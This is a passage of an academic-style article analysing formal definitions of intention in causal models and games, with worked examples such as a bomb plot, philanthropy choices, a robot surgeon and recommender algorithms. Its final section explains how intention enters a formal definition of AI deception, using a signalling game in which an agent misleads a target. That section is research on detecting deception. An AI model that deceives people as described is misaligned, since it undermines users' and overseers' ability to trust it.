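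The verdict is still hard to accept. Louis wants Sibella dead, knows that the bomb will kill her, and counts her death as a reason to use it. None of this changes between the rows of the table. It would be strange if he could rebut a charge of intending to kill her by proving that he estimated the risk of jail at one in four rather than one in ten.

Halpern gives an example of causation with the same arithmetic. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, either company could have saved them by holding back, and each is a cause. If 50 kilograms are enough, neither could have saved them alone, and under Halpern's 2015 definition only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80 kilograms, A is a cause and B is not even part of one, because A's 100 would have killed the fish alone and B's 60 would not.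 B's dumping is then in the same position as Sibella's death at 25 per cent.

Halpern says that the right answer at 80 kilograms is not clear, though B would typically count as a contributing cause in law. He suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame, which can give B some blame even where it is not a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define degrees of blameworthiness but not degrees of intention, so their definition of intention has no comparable way to represent that Sibella's death was 40 per cent of what Louis hoped to gain.

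### Effects that follow from other effects

The slack rule assumes that fixing one effect does not change the others. When one effect causes another, part (b) can exclude even a large benefit from what the agent intends. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. Studying gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If her grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {grades}, so under the definition she does not intend to get the job, even though the job alone would have been more than enough reason to study.

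Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think she intends both. They get this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that her grades give her and assigning the first 10 to it. The accomplishment and the job are then each worth 10, and neither causes the other. Not studying is worth 20 if both are guaranteed but only 10 if one is, so the pair is minimal. {Grades} is also still minimal, so the student now intends her grades, the accomplishment and the job. This repair works only if the modeller notices the problem and finds a suitable variable to add.

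AC3 has drawn a similar complaint. In their review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who shoots a man and a henchman who shoots him too, as he always does when the leader shoots. Either shot alone would have killed the man. If the leader had not shot, the henchman would not have either, and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot is a cause by itself. If only the henchman had not shot, the victim would still have died. The two shots together would meet AC2, but AC3 excludes the pair because the leader's shot meets AC2 by itself. The henchman's shot is therefore not even part of the cause, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable.

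The two cases have the same structure, since the job follows from the grades just as the henchman's shot follows from the leader's. In both, the clause discards the later effect because something earlier in the chain already brings it about. That is right for an irrelevant effect such as a sneeze, but the job and the henchman's shot would each have been enough on its own.

### The owner who bombs his own plane

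Lawyers may find the more ordinary exclusions just as troubling, such as the passengers' deaths in Ashton's bomb case. In his model, the bomb on board causes the explosion, which causes both the insurance payout and the deaths. The payout is again worth 100 and the shopping trip 1. Ashton gives no value for the deaths, but if we assume −30, planting the bomb is worth 70.

If the owner goes shopping and the payout is guaranteed, he gets 101. If the explosion is guaranteed instead, the payout and the deaths follow, and he gets 100 − 30 + 1 = 71, as he does if someone else puts the bomb on board. The bomb, the explosion and the payout are therefore each sufficient alone, and he intends all three. If only the deaths are guaranteed, he gets 1 − 30 = −29. Any sufficient set that contains the deaths must also contain something that is sufficient without them, so he does not intend them. Under the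 clause, the owner's means and end correctly count as intended, but the killing of everyone on board counts as unintended, like the loss of Alice's car.

The result for the payout depends on assigning 100 to a payout with no explosion, which Ashton finds awkward. Suppose instead that the owner values the insurance money only if the plane has exploded. Guaranteeing the payout alone then gives him only the shopping trip, worth 1. Guaranteeing the explosion still gives him 71, because the payout follows from it. Any sufficient set containing the payout now also contains the explosion or the bomb, either of which is sufficient without the payout. By part (b), the owner no longer intends to collect the insurance, even though that was the purpose of his plan.

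Ashton restates part (b) so that O′ has to be minimal only among the sets that contain O. Taken literally, this implies that the owner intends the deaths. The set {payout, deaths} is sufficient, since it gives him 100 − 30 + 1 = 71, and the only smaller set that still contains the deaths, {deaths}, is not sufficient. Likewise, Bob would intend the loss of Alice's car, because of the set {payout, car}, even if he cared nothing about it. The original clause avoids both results because it also considers {payout}, a subset that does not contain the effect in question. Ashton himself concludes that the owner does not directly intend the deaths, which agrees with the original clause.

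He covers the deaths with a separate clause for oblique intent, which is based on probability. That clause applies only to variables that the agent does not directly intend, so no effect can be both directly and obliquely intended. It also covers trivial effects, such as the owner not going shopping, which Ashton calls slightly strange but not particularly important. A practical advantage is that a court could show that an algorithm knew what else would happen without identifying exactly what it was aiming at.

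This answer works well when the excluded effect is nearly certain, as with the passengers, or with Sibella if she is sure to be at the table. It does not cover a death that the agent wants but thinks unlikely. Suppose Rufus's death is certain and worth 60 to Louis, the expected loss from jail is 50, and Sibella's death is worth 400 but she has only a 10 per cent chance of coming to lunch. Her death contributes 40 in expectation, so planting the bomb is worth 60 + 40 − 50 = 50. Doing nothing is worth 60 if Rufus dies anyway, and 40 if Sibella dies anyway in the settings where the bomb would have killed her. So even if she comes and the bomb kills her, Louis did not directly intend her death, and at a 10 per cent chance it was too unlikely for him to have obliquely intended it.

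If she had been certain to come, planting the bomb would have been worth 410 to Louis. One guaranteed death would have given him 60 or 400, depending on whose it was, and both would have given him 460, so he would have intended both. The only reason he does not count as intending both is that she was unlikely to come.

Ashton rules this out by including, among his desiderata for a definition of intent, the legal principle that an intended result need not be likely. He also holds that the agent must foresee the result, that foresight and causation should be judged from the agent's point of view, that intent does not depend on success, and that intent should be consistent between means and ends. Ward and colleagues maintain that their definition satisfies several of these desiderata and that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does not.

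Part (a) alone does not cause the definition's problem with unlikely effects. Suppose an assassin takes a shot with a 1 per cent chance of success, the death is worth 1,000 to him, and shooting loses him 1. His expected gain is 10 − 1 = 9. If the death were guaranteed in the settings where he would have hit, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so he counts as intending the death. Louis, by contrast, also has a more certain gain in view, and part (b) removes the less certain gain from what he intends once the other is sufficient.

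### How hard the clause is to check

Part (b) also means that applying the definition can take a lot of computation. To show that an agent intends an effect, one must find a set that contains it and show that every strict subset fails the test. A model with 20 outcome variables has 2²⁰ sets, or a little over a million, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Solving a problem in the more familiar class NP means deciding whether there is something that can be checked quickly once found. For Σ₂ᴾ, it means deciding whether there is something that withstands every possible challenge. Here the candidate is the superset O′, and the challenges are its strict subsets. The form of the definition places the problem in Σ₂ᴾ if expected utilities can be computed quickly, and the conjecture is that it is among the hardest problems in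 that class.

The superset clause seems to add one of the layers of computational complexity. Halpern proved that checking whether a given set of variables is a cause under his 2015 definition combines an NP-complete problem (checking AC1 and AC2) with a co-NP-complete one (checking AC1 and AC3). For a single variable, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is NP-complete. But checking whether an action is *part* of some cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note, because one must also search for the rest of the cause.

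With additive payoffs and separate effects, the second layer disappears. Adding a benefit to a sufficient set of benefits cannot make it insufficient, so one can check that such a set is minimal by removing one member at a time. Finding the right set can still be hard. If every value is a whole number, a benefit worth 1 is intended exactly when some of the other benefits add up to the slack. Deciding whether any do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, though standard methods solve it quickly when the numbers are small. The verdicts can also be erratic. If the other benefits are worth 3, 5 and 9, the agent intends the benefit worth 1 when the slack is 8 or 9, but not when it is 7 or 10.

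Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the general problem to be manageable in practice, because few outcomes usually matter to an agent. If no set needs more than k members, the time required grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables and actions. With 20 variables and k = 3, there are 1,350 non-empty sets to try. But the sets can be large when an agent gains a little from each of many outcomes. If an action brings 20 separate benefits worth 1 each and the slack is 2, a sufficient set can leave out only two of them. Every minimal set then has 18 members, and a search that stops at three would find no intended effect.

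## The alternatives with which the action is compared

In nearly every example so far, the agent's only alternative was to do nothing. When there are several alternatives, both clauses of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition compare the action with whichever member of REF(a) does best when the effects in question are guaranteed. Adding an alternative can make a smaller set of effects sufficient, so that a larger set that was minimal before no longer is. The agent's intended effects can therefore change even though its beliefs, payoffs and action stay the same.

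### Schools and clinics

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and either of his two programmes has an overhead of 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, so it is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Daniel chooses programme 1, so a set of effects is sufficient if guaranteeing it makes some alternative worth at least 8.

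| Effects guaranteed | Programme 2 | Doing nothing | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 |

If REF(a) contains both programme 2 and doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools alone would make Daniel switch to programme 2, because he would gain a clinic. {Schools} is then the only minimal set, so he does not intend to support the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this result because he cares about schools and clinics equally. If REF(a) contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing either effect alone would not make him switch, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends both.

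The definition therefore gives the intuitive answer only if the comparison excludes programme 2, the one Daniel came closest to choosing. Programme 2 supports more clinics than programme 1, so including it makes the clinics a reason against what he did. The schools explain why he preferred programme 1 to programme 2, but explaining why he gave anything at all requires both the schools and the clinics.

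### The rescuer's shoes and the two jobs

Sometimes a larger reference set gives a better answer. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to him and any rescue subtracts 1, but saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and saving the other two is worth 20 − 1 − 10.5 = 8.5, so he saves George. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want to say that he intended to spare his shoes as well as to save George.

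If REF(a) contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. Doing nothing is worth 10 if George is guaranteed to survive, but guaranteeing that the shoes stay intact adds nothing, because doing nothing doesn't put them at risk. If REF(a) also contains rescuing Tom and Jim, he intends both to save George and to keep the shoes intact. That rescue is worth only 8.5 with nothing guaranteed, which is less than 9, but it is worth 20 − 1 = 19 if the shoes are guaranteed to survive and 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 if George is. {George} and {shoes} are therefore both minimal.

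Their third example is a choice between two jobs. Each job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to the agent, and has an overhead of 1. The first would impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 to him, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 in total. The second is worth 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, and having no job is worth 0.

Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Having no job would be worth 5 if the money were guaranteed and 3 if her admiration were guaranteed, but 5 + 3 = 8 if both were. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress her. Guaranteeing the money leaves the second job's value at 6, because it pays the same anyway, while guaranteeing her admiration raises it to 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the comparison with the second job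 treats the money as a given. The first answer seems to explain why he took a job at all, and the second why he took that particular job.

### Who chooses the reference set

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the agent's action with every other available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left the choice of alternatives open, and later definitions do the same. Hammond and colleagues write the set of alternative decisions under consideration as alt(d), and Ward and colleagues use a set of policies, REF(π).

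Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that this allows ad hoc choices. They reply that there may be too many actions to check, that people often compare what they are doing only with doing nothing or with what everyone expects them to do, and that society may regard some other option as the moral choice, as with Tom and Jim. They accept that these considerations will not always determine a single set, so people may disagree about what an agent intended because they disagree about the right model.

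The reply about the number of actions justifies an approximation, but in Daniel's case the smaller set is meant to give the correct answer. The appeal to morality brings in something that may have played no part in the agent's thinking. If nobody expected the man to save Tom and Jim, a modeller might leave that rescue out, and the man would then not count as intending to spare his shoes, even if they were the reason for his choice. The reply about what people compare seems the best of the three, because evidence can support or undermine it. But it is less helpful for an algorithm that calculates the expected utility of every available action. Such an algorithm does compare its choice with all the others, and in Daniel's case that comparison gives the wrong result.

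Doing nothing also cannot serve as the reference when the agent did nothing. Ashton notes that an omission can be a crime if the agent had a duty of care towards someone in danger. Suppose a lifeguard lets a swimmer drown because he stands to inherit 10. A rescue would have succeeded, but the effort would have subtracted 1, so doing nothing is worth 10 to him and the rescue is worth −1. If the death is guaranteed, attempting a rescue is worth 10 − 1 = 9, still less than 10. It reaches 10 only if the model also has a variable for the effort and fixes that at zero. The lifeguard then intends both to let the swimmer die and to spare himself the effort. If the model instead subtracts the effort directly from the value of the action, no set of effects is enough to bring the rescue up to 10, and he intends nothing.

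### Equally good alternatives

Suppose a killer can use poison or a gun. The victim's death is worth 10 to him, and using either method subtracts 1, so each is worth 9. He uses poison. If REF(a) contains only doing nothing, he intends the death, because doing nothing would be worth 10 if the victim were going to die anyway. But if REF(a) also contains the gun, the empty set is already sufficient, because the gun is worth 9, the same as the poison, even with nothing guaranteed. No other set can then be minimal, as when Bob was indifferent about lighting the fire, so the killer does not intend the death or anything else.

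An action always ties with itself, which is one reason Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude a from REF(a), but their definition still allows a duplicate of a. A modeller who lists "pour the poison with the left hand" and "pour the poison with the right hand" as separate actions creates a tie. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending an action, which requires only that the agent had a choice and that no other action was better. By that definition, the killer intended to poison the victim, although he intended none of the effects of doing so.

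A slightly worse weapon does not cause this problem as long as doing nothing is also in REF(a). If using the gun reduces the killer's utility by 1.1, that option is worth 8.9, so the empty set is no longer sufficient. When the death is guaranteed, using the gun is still worth 8.9 but doing nothing is worth 10, so the killer intends the death. The same discontinuity affects the man with the new shoes. If ruining them would reduce his utility by 10.01, he intends both to save George and to spare the shoes. If it would reduce his utility by exactly 10, the two rescues are both worth 9 and he intends neither.

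The version of the definition in the conference proceedings avoids this problem by requiring an alternative to be strictly better. The gun's 9 does not exceed the poison's 9, so the empty set fails, while {death} still passes because 10 exceeds 9. An agent is often indifferent between two ways of doing the same thing, which weakens the argument for the full version, that exact indifference is rare. It may be rare when the choice is between acting and doing nothing. The proceedings version also fails in a common kind of case, when an action has no downside.

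Ashton's restated minimality clause also avoids the problem, because it excludes subsets that lack the effect in question, including the empty set. The killer then intends the death, but he also intends every other effect of his action. If the poison and the gun have the same effects, fixing any one effect leaves the gun exactly as good as the poison. The killer would therefore intend to distress the victim's dog, even if he were fond of it.

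### The best alternative or one at a time

Ward and colleagues' wording suggests a different way of using the reference set. Their Definition 6 requires that some policy in REF(π) be at least as good as the chosen one when the effects are fixed, and that no smaller set of effects satisfy the same inequality. Because the inequality refers to a particular alternative policy, the natural reading is that smaller sets must fail to satisfy it for that policy, not for every policy in REF(π). Their appendix supports this reading by restating Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition "w.r.t." a single alternative policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also summarises their account as asking why the agent chose its policy over an alternative.

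On the one-at-a-time reading, one finds the minimal sets for each alternative separately, and the agent intends an effect if it belongs to any of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's clauses use the best-alternative reading, since they take the maximum over REF(a) each time. With every alternative in the reference set, the two readings give these results:

| Action | Intended, best alternative | Intended, one at a time |
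|---|---|---|
| Daniel's programme 1 | Schools | Schools, clinics |
| The first job | Girlfriend's admiration | Girlfriend's admiration, money |
| Saving George | George's survival, intact shoes | George's survival, intact shoes |
| Poison, with an equally good gun | Nothing | Death |

On the one-at-a-time reading, Daniel intends to support the clinics because the comparison with doing nothing still counts, regardless of the comparison with programme 2. The killer intends the death for the same reason. He intends nothing compared with using the gun, but this no longer cancels what he intends compared with doing nothing.

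Ward and colleagues need the one-at-a-time reading for their own example of a recommendation algorithm, which can show users what they like or show them addictive content. Either way the user is certain to watch, which is worth 1. They say that if the algorithm shows addictive content, it intentionally causes the user to watch. On the best-alternative reading, that is false if REF(π) contains the policy of showing users what they like, because the two policies tie. On the one-at-a-time reading, it can be true because of a worse policy, such as always showing comedy. That policy is worth 0.5, because half the time the user prefers drama and would not watch, but it would be worth 1 if the user were guaranteed to watch. The algorithm still has no intention relative to showing users what they like, which seems right, since it had no reason to prefer addictive content.

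Ward and colleagues exclude such ties in a theorem showing that their definition agrees with a version based on observed behaviour. They assume that the agent chooses one policy over another only if the chosen policy is strictly better. The algorithm that shows addictive content does not meet this condition when the alternative is to show users what they like.

Every effect that is intended under the best-alternative test is also intended on the one-at-a-time reading, which may add others. A set passes the best-alternative test exactly when it passes against at least one alternative. If no smaller set passes against any alternative, then no smaller set passes against the alternative that the full set passes against, so the set is also minimal on the one-at-a-time reading. On that reading, each new alternative can therefore add intended effects but cannot remove any.

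Some of these additions are trivial. Suppose the killer can choose between two equally effective poisons that each cost 1. The one he uses turns the tea a shade of brown that he prefers, and the nicer colour is worth 0.01 to him. Using it is therefore worth 10 − 1 + 0.01 = 9.01, and using the other poison is worth 9. If the tea were guaranteed to have the nicer colour, the other poison would be just as good, so he intends the colour as well as the death. If REF(a) contained only doing nothing, he would intend only the death, because the colour is worth much less to him than the 1 that the poison costs.

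The best-alternative reading also counts the colour as intended. The only proper subset of a one-member set is the empty set, so the colour is excluded only if the empty set is sufficient, which requires a tie between the action and its best alternative. A second bottle of the poison the killer prefers would create such a tie, but the best-alternative reading would then exclude the death too. On the one-at-a-time reading, he intends both the death and the colour, however many bottles he has.

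The two readings differ more clearly when an alternative is terrible. Suppose a man reads a newspaper beside his sleeping brother, whom he could have shot. The pleasure of reading is worth 2 to him and his brother's survival is worth 50, so reading the newspaper is worth 52, sitting idle 50, and shooting his brother 0. Shooting would be as good as reading the newspaper only if both the pleasure and his brother's survival were guaranteed, so on the one-at-a-time reading he reads the newspaper intending that his brother survive. On the best-alternative reading, he intends only the pleasure, because guaranteeing it is enough to raise the value of sitting idle to 52.

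Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem in their account of praise. It would be strange to praise a man for somebody's survival just because he could have shot that person but did nothing. They therefore measure praise against a default action, typically doing nothing. Without a similar restriction, ordinary behaviour would count under the one-at-a-time reading as intended to prevent every disaster the agent could have caused.

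### Intending one thing rather than another

These results seem less strange if the description includes the alternative. The killer intended the nicer colour *rather than* the colour the other poison would have given the tea, and the man with the newspaper intended his brother to live *rather than* be shot. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues that at least some intentions, and perhaps all, have this form, relating an agent to an alternative as well as to an action. Ward and colleagues use an alternative to test whether an agent intentionally caused an effect, but they leave it out of the conclusion.

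Peet discusses a case that resembles the choice between two weapons. Millie posts a bomb to the Smiths' house, wanting to kill either Mr or Ms Smith, and Mr Smith opens it. Peet holds that she intended to kill him rather than neither of them, but did not intend to kill him rather than Ms Smith. The one-at-a-time reading would give the same result if Millie had been able to choose which of them to send the bomb to, with the same payoff either way. She would have intended Mr Smith's death relative to sending nothing, but not relative to sending the bomb to Ms Smith.

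Peet uses a similar contrast to argue that Michael, who plays two video games at once, can intend to hit either target without being irrational. Michael knows he cannot hit both, so his intentions would conflict if he simply intended to hit each target. But he can consistently intend to hit the first rather than neither and the second rather than neither.

Peet's account disagrees with the formal definitions about side effects. In Peet's main example, Ben is being paid $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house when he discovers a family inside. He does not want to kill them, but he continues because he wants the money. Peet holds that Ben had no unqualified intention to kill the family, but did intend to kill them rather than stop pumping. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Ben and the deaths −30, so that pumping is worth 70. If the money were guaranteed either way, stopping would be worth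 100 and he would stop. If the deaths were guaranteed either way, stopping would be worth −30 and he would still pump. On either formal reading, he therefore intends to get the money and does not intend the deaths, even relative to stopping. The results differ because Peet's contrast covers what Ben chose to accept, and the deaths gave him no reason to act, which the formal definitions require for intention.

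One objection to Peet is that such a state is not really an intention because it fails Bratman's conditions. Ben does not look for means of killing the family and would not try to stop them from leaving. Peet replies that this is at best a dispute about terminology. Ben's commitment still affects his planning, since he has to overcome his scruples, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. Peet also argues that the commitment belongs to the same general kind of mental state as an unqualified intention.

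That reply may be enough for a theory of planning, but the terminology matters in law. Ashton's plane owner also chose the passengers' deaths rather than give up the insurance money, so describing this as an intention to kill would blur the line between direct and oblique intent. Peet's view also still requires choosing a reference set. He suggests that, by default, saying someone intends to do something means that they intend to do it rather than not do it. This would normally require ranking the action above every alternative, but he allows that the ranking may cover only realistic or relevant ones. A court asking whether the killer intended the death, without a "rather than", therefore still has to decide which alternatives are relevant.

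## Minimality over chance settings in causal games

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's lung surgeon intended to affect whether his patient lived, but he did not intend the patient's death. In a similar example that Ward and colleagues take from Ashton, a robot surgeon removes a brain tumour from a patient who will probably die during the operation but would certainly die without it. Suppose that the chance of survival is 10 per cent, and that the robot gains 100 units of utility if the patient survives and loses 1 by operating. Operating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. Withholding surgery would have an expected utility of 10 if the patient were guaranteed to survive in the settings where the operation would have succeeded. Because 10 is greater than 9, the robot intended to affect whether the patient lived. Definition 4.4 does not determine whether the robot intended survival or death,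 because it identifies the variables an agent intends to affect and not their intended values.

### The best possible value

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the rule for values in Definition 4.8. An agent intends to bring about the value o of a variable O if three conditions hold:

- the agent intended to affect O, in the sense of Definition 4.4
- the agent thinks that the action could result in O = o
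- no other value that the agent thinks the action could produce has a higher expected utility than o

The third condition compares expected utilities after fixing O at one value in every setting. The printed formula has the same value on both sides of the inequality, which must be a misprint, since the condition would then exclude nothing. For the robot surgeon, fixing the patient as alive gives an expected utility of 100 − 1 = 99 and fixing the patient as dead gives −1, so the robot intended the patient to live. This verdict depends only on the robot's prior beliefs, so it is the same whether or not the patient survives.

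Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this matches ordinary usage when an action's result is fairly certain, but they suggest that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the result is uncertain. They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient who has a 30 per cent chance of complete remission. They add that a person can hope for any reasonably good outcome, such as a prize above $10,000, and not only the best one. This difference in wording matters less in law, where an assassin can directly intend a death that he only hopes for.

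Hammond and colleagues translate the rule into structural causal games as their Definition 35. They keep the three conditions, correct the inequality, and replace the single utility function with the sum of the agent's utility nodes. Their example has two robots in a warehouse. Robot one moves quickly, which may break something, and robot two patrols when it sees this. Patrolling obstructs robot one and reduces its payoff to 0. Hammond and colleagues conclude that robot two does not intend the obstruction, because the minimal set contains only robot two's own utility node.

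The conclusion is right, since robot one's payoff doesn't affect robot two's. But the minimal set explains little about why robot two patrols. If an agent has only one utility node, fixing that node at its value under the chosen action makes any alternative exactly as good. The node therefore passes the guarantee test whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues argue that Definition 4.8 can select an outcome the agent had no influence over. Their example is the recommendation algorithm from the previous section, which can match a user's taste or show addictive content. They suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high reward whatever it shows. They don't put a number on this reward, so suppose it is 3, ordinary watching gives a reward of 1, and the user falls asleep 20 per cent of the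 time.

| Setting | Probability | Payoff from addictive content | Payoff from always comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Asleep, app running | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected payoff | | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Let H record what the user does. If we fix H in every setting at its value under the addictive policy, always showing comedy is also worth 1.4, so the algorithm intends to affect H. H can take two values under its policy, watching and sleeping with the app running. Fixing H at watching in every setting gives 1, and fixing it at sleeping gives 3. By Definition 4.8, the algorithm therefore intends the user to sleep with the app running, although it cannot influence this. It does not intend the user to watch, although that was its reason for choosing addictive content.

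The full objection requires H to have a separate value for a sleeping user, but in Ward and colleagues' original model H has only two values, watching and not watching. If we keep those two values, count the sleeping user as watching, and attach the extra reward to sleep itself, watching becomes the best value and is intended under Definition 4.8. The definition still wrongly gives this verdict when the user is asleep and would have "watched" anything.

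### Fixing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues' Definition 6 removes the search for a best value. It instead asks in which settings the outcome gave the agent a reason to choose its policy. For this they use a contextual intervention, which fixes a variable in a chosen group of settings and leaves its usual equation in place in all the others. If w is the group of settings chosen for a variable Y, and e is the actual setting,

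Y = its value in e under the chosen policy, if e is in w

Y = the result of its usual equation, if e is not in w

An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if the following conditions hold:

1. There is a set Y that contains O, and each variable in Y has its own group of settings. The setting e belongs to the group of every variable in O.
2. Some alternative policy in REF(π) is worth at least as much as π once each variable in Y has been fixed in its own group of settings.
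3. Nothing smaller is enough. We can neither drop a variable from Y nor drop a setting from any variable's group and still satisfy condition 2.

Bob's fire shows why each variable needs its own group of settings. In the earlier version, the insurer pays with probability 0.8 and the wind carries the flames to Alice's car with probability 0.5. The payout is worth 10 and the fire costs 1. If Bob now values the loss of the car at 4, lighting the fire is worth 8 + 2 − 1 = 9. Staying at home is worth only 8 if the payout is fixed in both settings where the insurer pays. Also fixing the loss of the car in the setting where the insurer pays and the wind blows towards it adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which brings the total to 9.6 and exceeds the value of lighting the fire. Removing any item from this collection leaves less than 9, so the payout's group contains two settings and the car's group contains one.

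The slack rule still applies if payoffs add up and effects don't affect each other, but each item is now a single effect in a single setting, weighted by the probability of that setting. Bob can leave out the loss of the car when the insurer refuses to pay, because it contributes only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than his slack of 1. So he intends to burn the car if the insurer pays but not if the insurer refuses, although he wants it burned just as much in both cases.

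Searching for minimal sets also takes more computation when the sets contain pairs of a variable and a setting, rather than variables alone. A model with 20 outcome variables has about a million sets of variables. If there are ten settings, the model has 200 pairs, which form about 10⁶⁰ sets.

### The recommender, the surgeon and the spy

In the recommender's case, we need to fix H only in the setting where the user is awake and prefers drama. Always showing comedy is then worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4, the same as the addictive policy. Fixing H when the user is asleep adds nothing, because the reward is the same under both policies. The algorithm therefore does not intentionally cause what happens when the user falls asleep, which is the result Ward and colleagues wanted.

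But for the same reason, minimality also excludes the setting where the user prefers comedy. The algorithm intentionally causes only the drama lover to watch when the alternative is always showing comedy, and only the comedy lover when the alternative is always showing drama. Ward and colleagues' general claim that the addictive policy intentionally causes watching therefore needs both alternatives in the reference set, or a single alternative that would lose both kinds of user.

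The robot surgeon intentionally causes survival in the setting where the operation works. In the other setting the patient dies under either policy, so fixing the death is unnecessary and the robot does not intend it. In a harder version, with probability 0.5 the operation saves the patient, with probability 0.1 it kills a patient who would have recovered unaided, and with probability 0.4 it makes no difference because the patient dies anyway. Operating is worth 50 − 1 = 49 and withholding surgery is worth 10. Fixing the result only where the operation saves the patient raises the value of withholding surgery to 60, which is more than the value of operating. The robot therefore does not intend the death in the setting where the operation kills the patient, even though it causes that death, because minimality excludes that setting.

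Unlike Definition 4.8, Definition 6 does not directly describe a failed intention. If the patient dies, the robot did not cause survival in that setting, so we can express its aim only by pointing to another setting in which it would have intentionally caused survival. The same is true of an assassin who misses. Ashton requires that intent not depend on success, and Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement because it uses the agent's beliefs rather than reality. Their claim is defensible if a charge of attempted murder may rest on a setting the assassin thought possible, but this reasoning requires one more step than asking what he intentionally caused in the actual setting.

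Ward and colleagues introduce settings with the example of a spy who knows whether a minefield lies to the east or the west and signals to enemy submarines to lead them into it. Suppose that the two settings are equally likely, that success is worth 1, that signalling costs 0.1 and that staying silent yields 0. Signalling is then worth 0.9. Fixing the submarines' course in only one setting makes silence worth 0.5, while fixing it in both makes silence worth 1. The spy therefore intentionally sends the submarines east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. Definition 4.8 cannot make this distinction, because fixing either course everywhere succeeds half the time. The two courses tie, and the spy counts as intending both in every setting.

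Ward and colleagues also consider settings in which the signal never arrives and the submarines choose a direction at random. If they enter the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause it, since they would have taken the same course if he had stayed silent.

### Intention in the definition of deception

The 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy* had already used a clause of this kind. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) summarise it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*: an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative one. The guarantee test is the same as in the 2024 definition, but it applies to a game with several agents, whereas Definition 6 covers one agent making one decision. The outcome to be fixed can therefore be another agent's decision.

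Under the 2023 definition, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T wants to attack only a weak opponent, and its best policy is to attack if and only if S retreats.

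| Policy of S | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, T guaranteed not to attack a weak S | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

S always defends. Sahbane and colleagues find that S intends to prevent the attack relative to the honest policy, because S would switch to honesty if T were guaranteed not to attack. Fixing T's decision in the weak setting is enough, since T would not attack a strong S under either policy. By minimality over settings, S therefore has this intention only in the weak setting, where T's belief is false and S deceives T.

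*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* notes that the intention clause excludes accidental misleading. Suppose S gained 1 by defending, whatever its type, and did not care whether T attacked. S would still defend when weak, and this would still mislead T, but S would not be deceiving T because it would have no reason to influence T's decision.

The clause applies to T's decision, not T's belief. In philosophical accounts, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause a false belief. The formal definition requires only that S intend T's decision and that T have a false belief that S does not share. Under this definition, a seller who wants a customer to sign can deceive the customer without caring what the customer believes.

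### Theorems on causation and paths

Ward and colleagues prove several results about Definition 6. The numbering below follows the longer version of their paper and differs from that of the published version.

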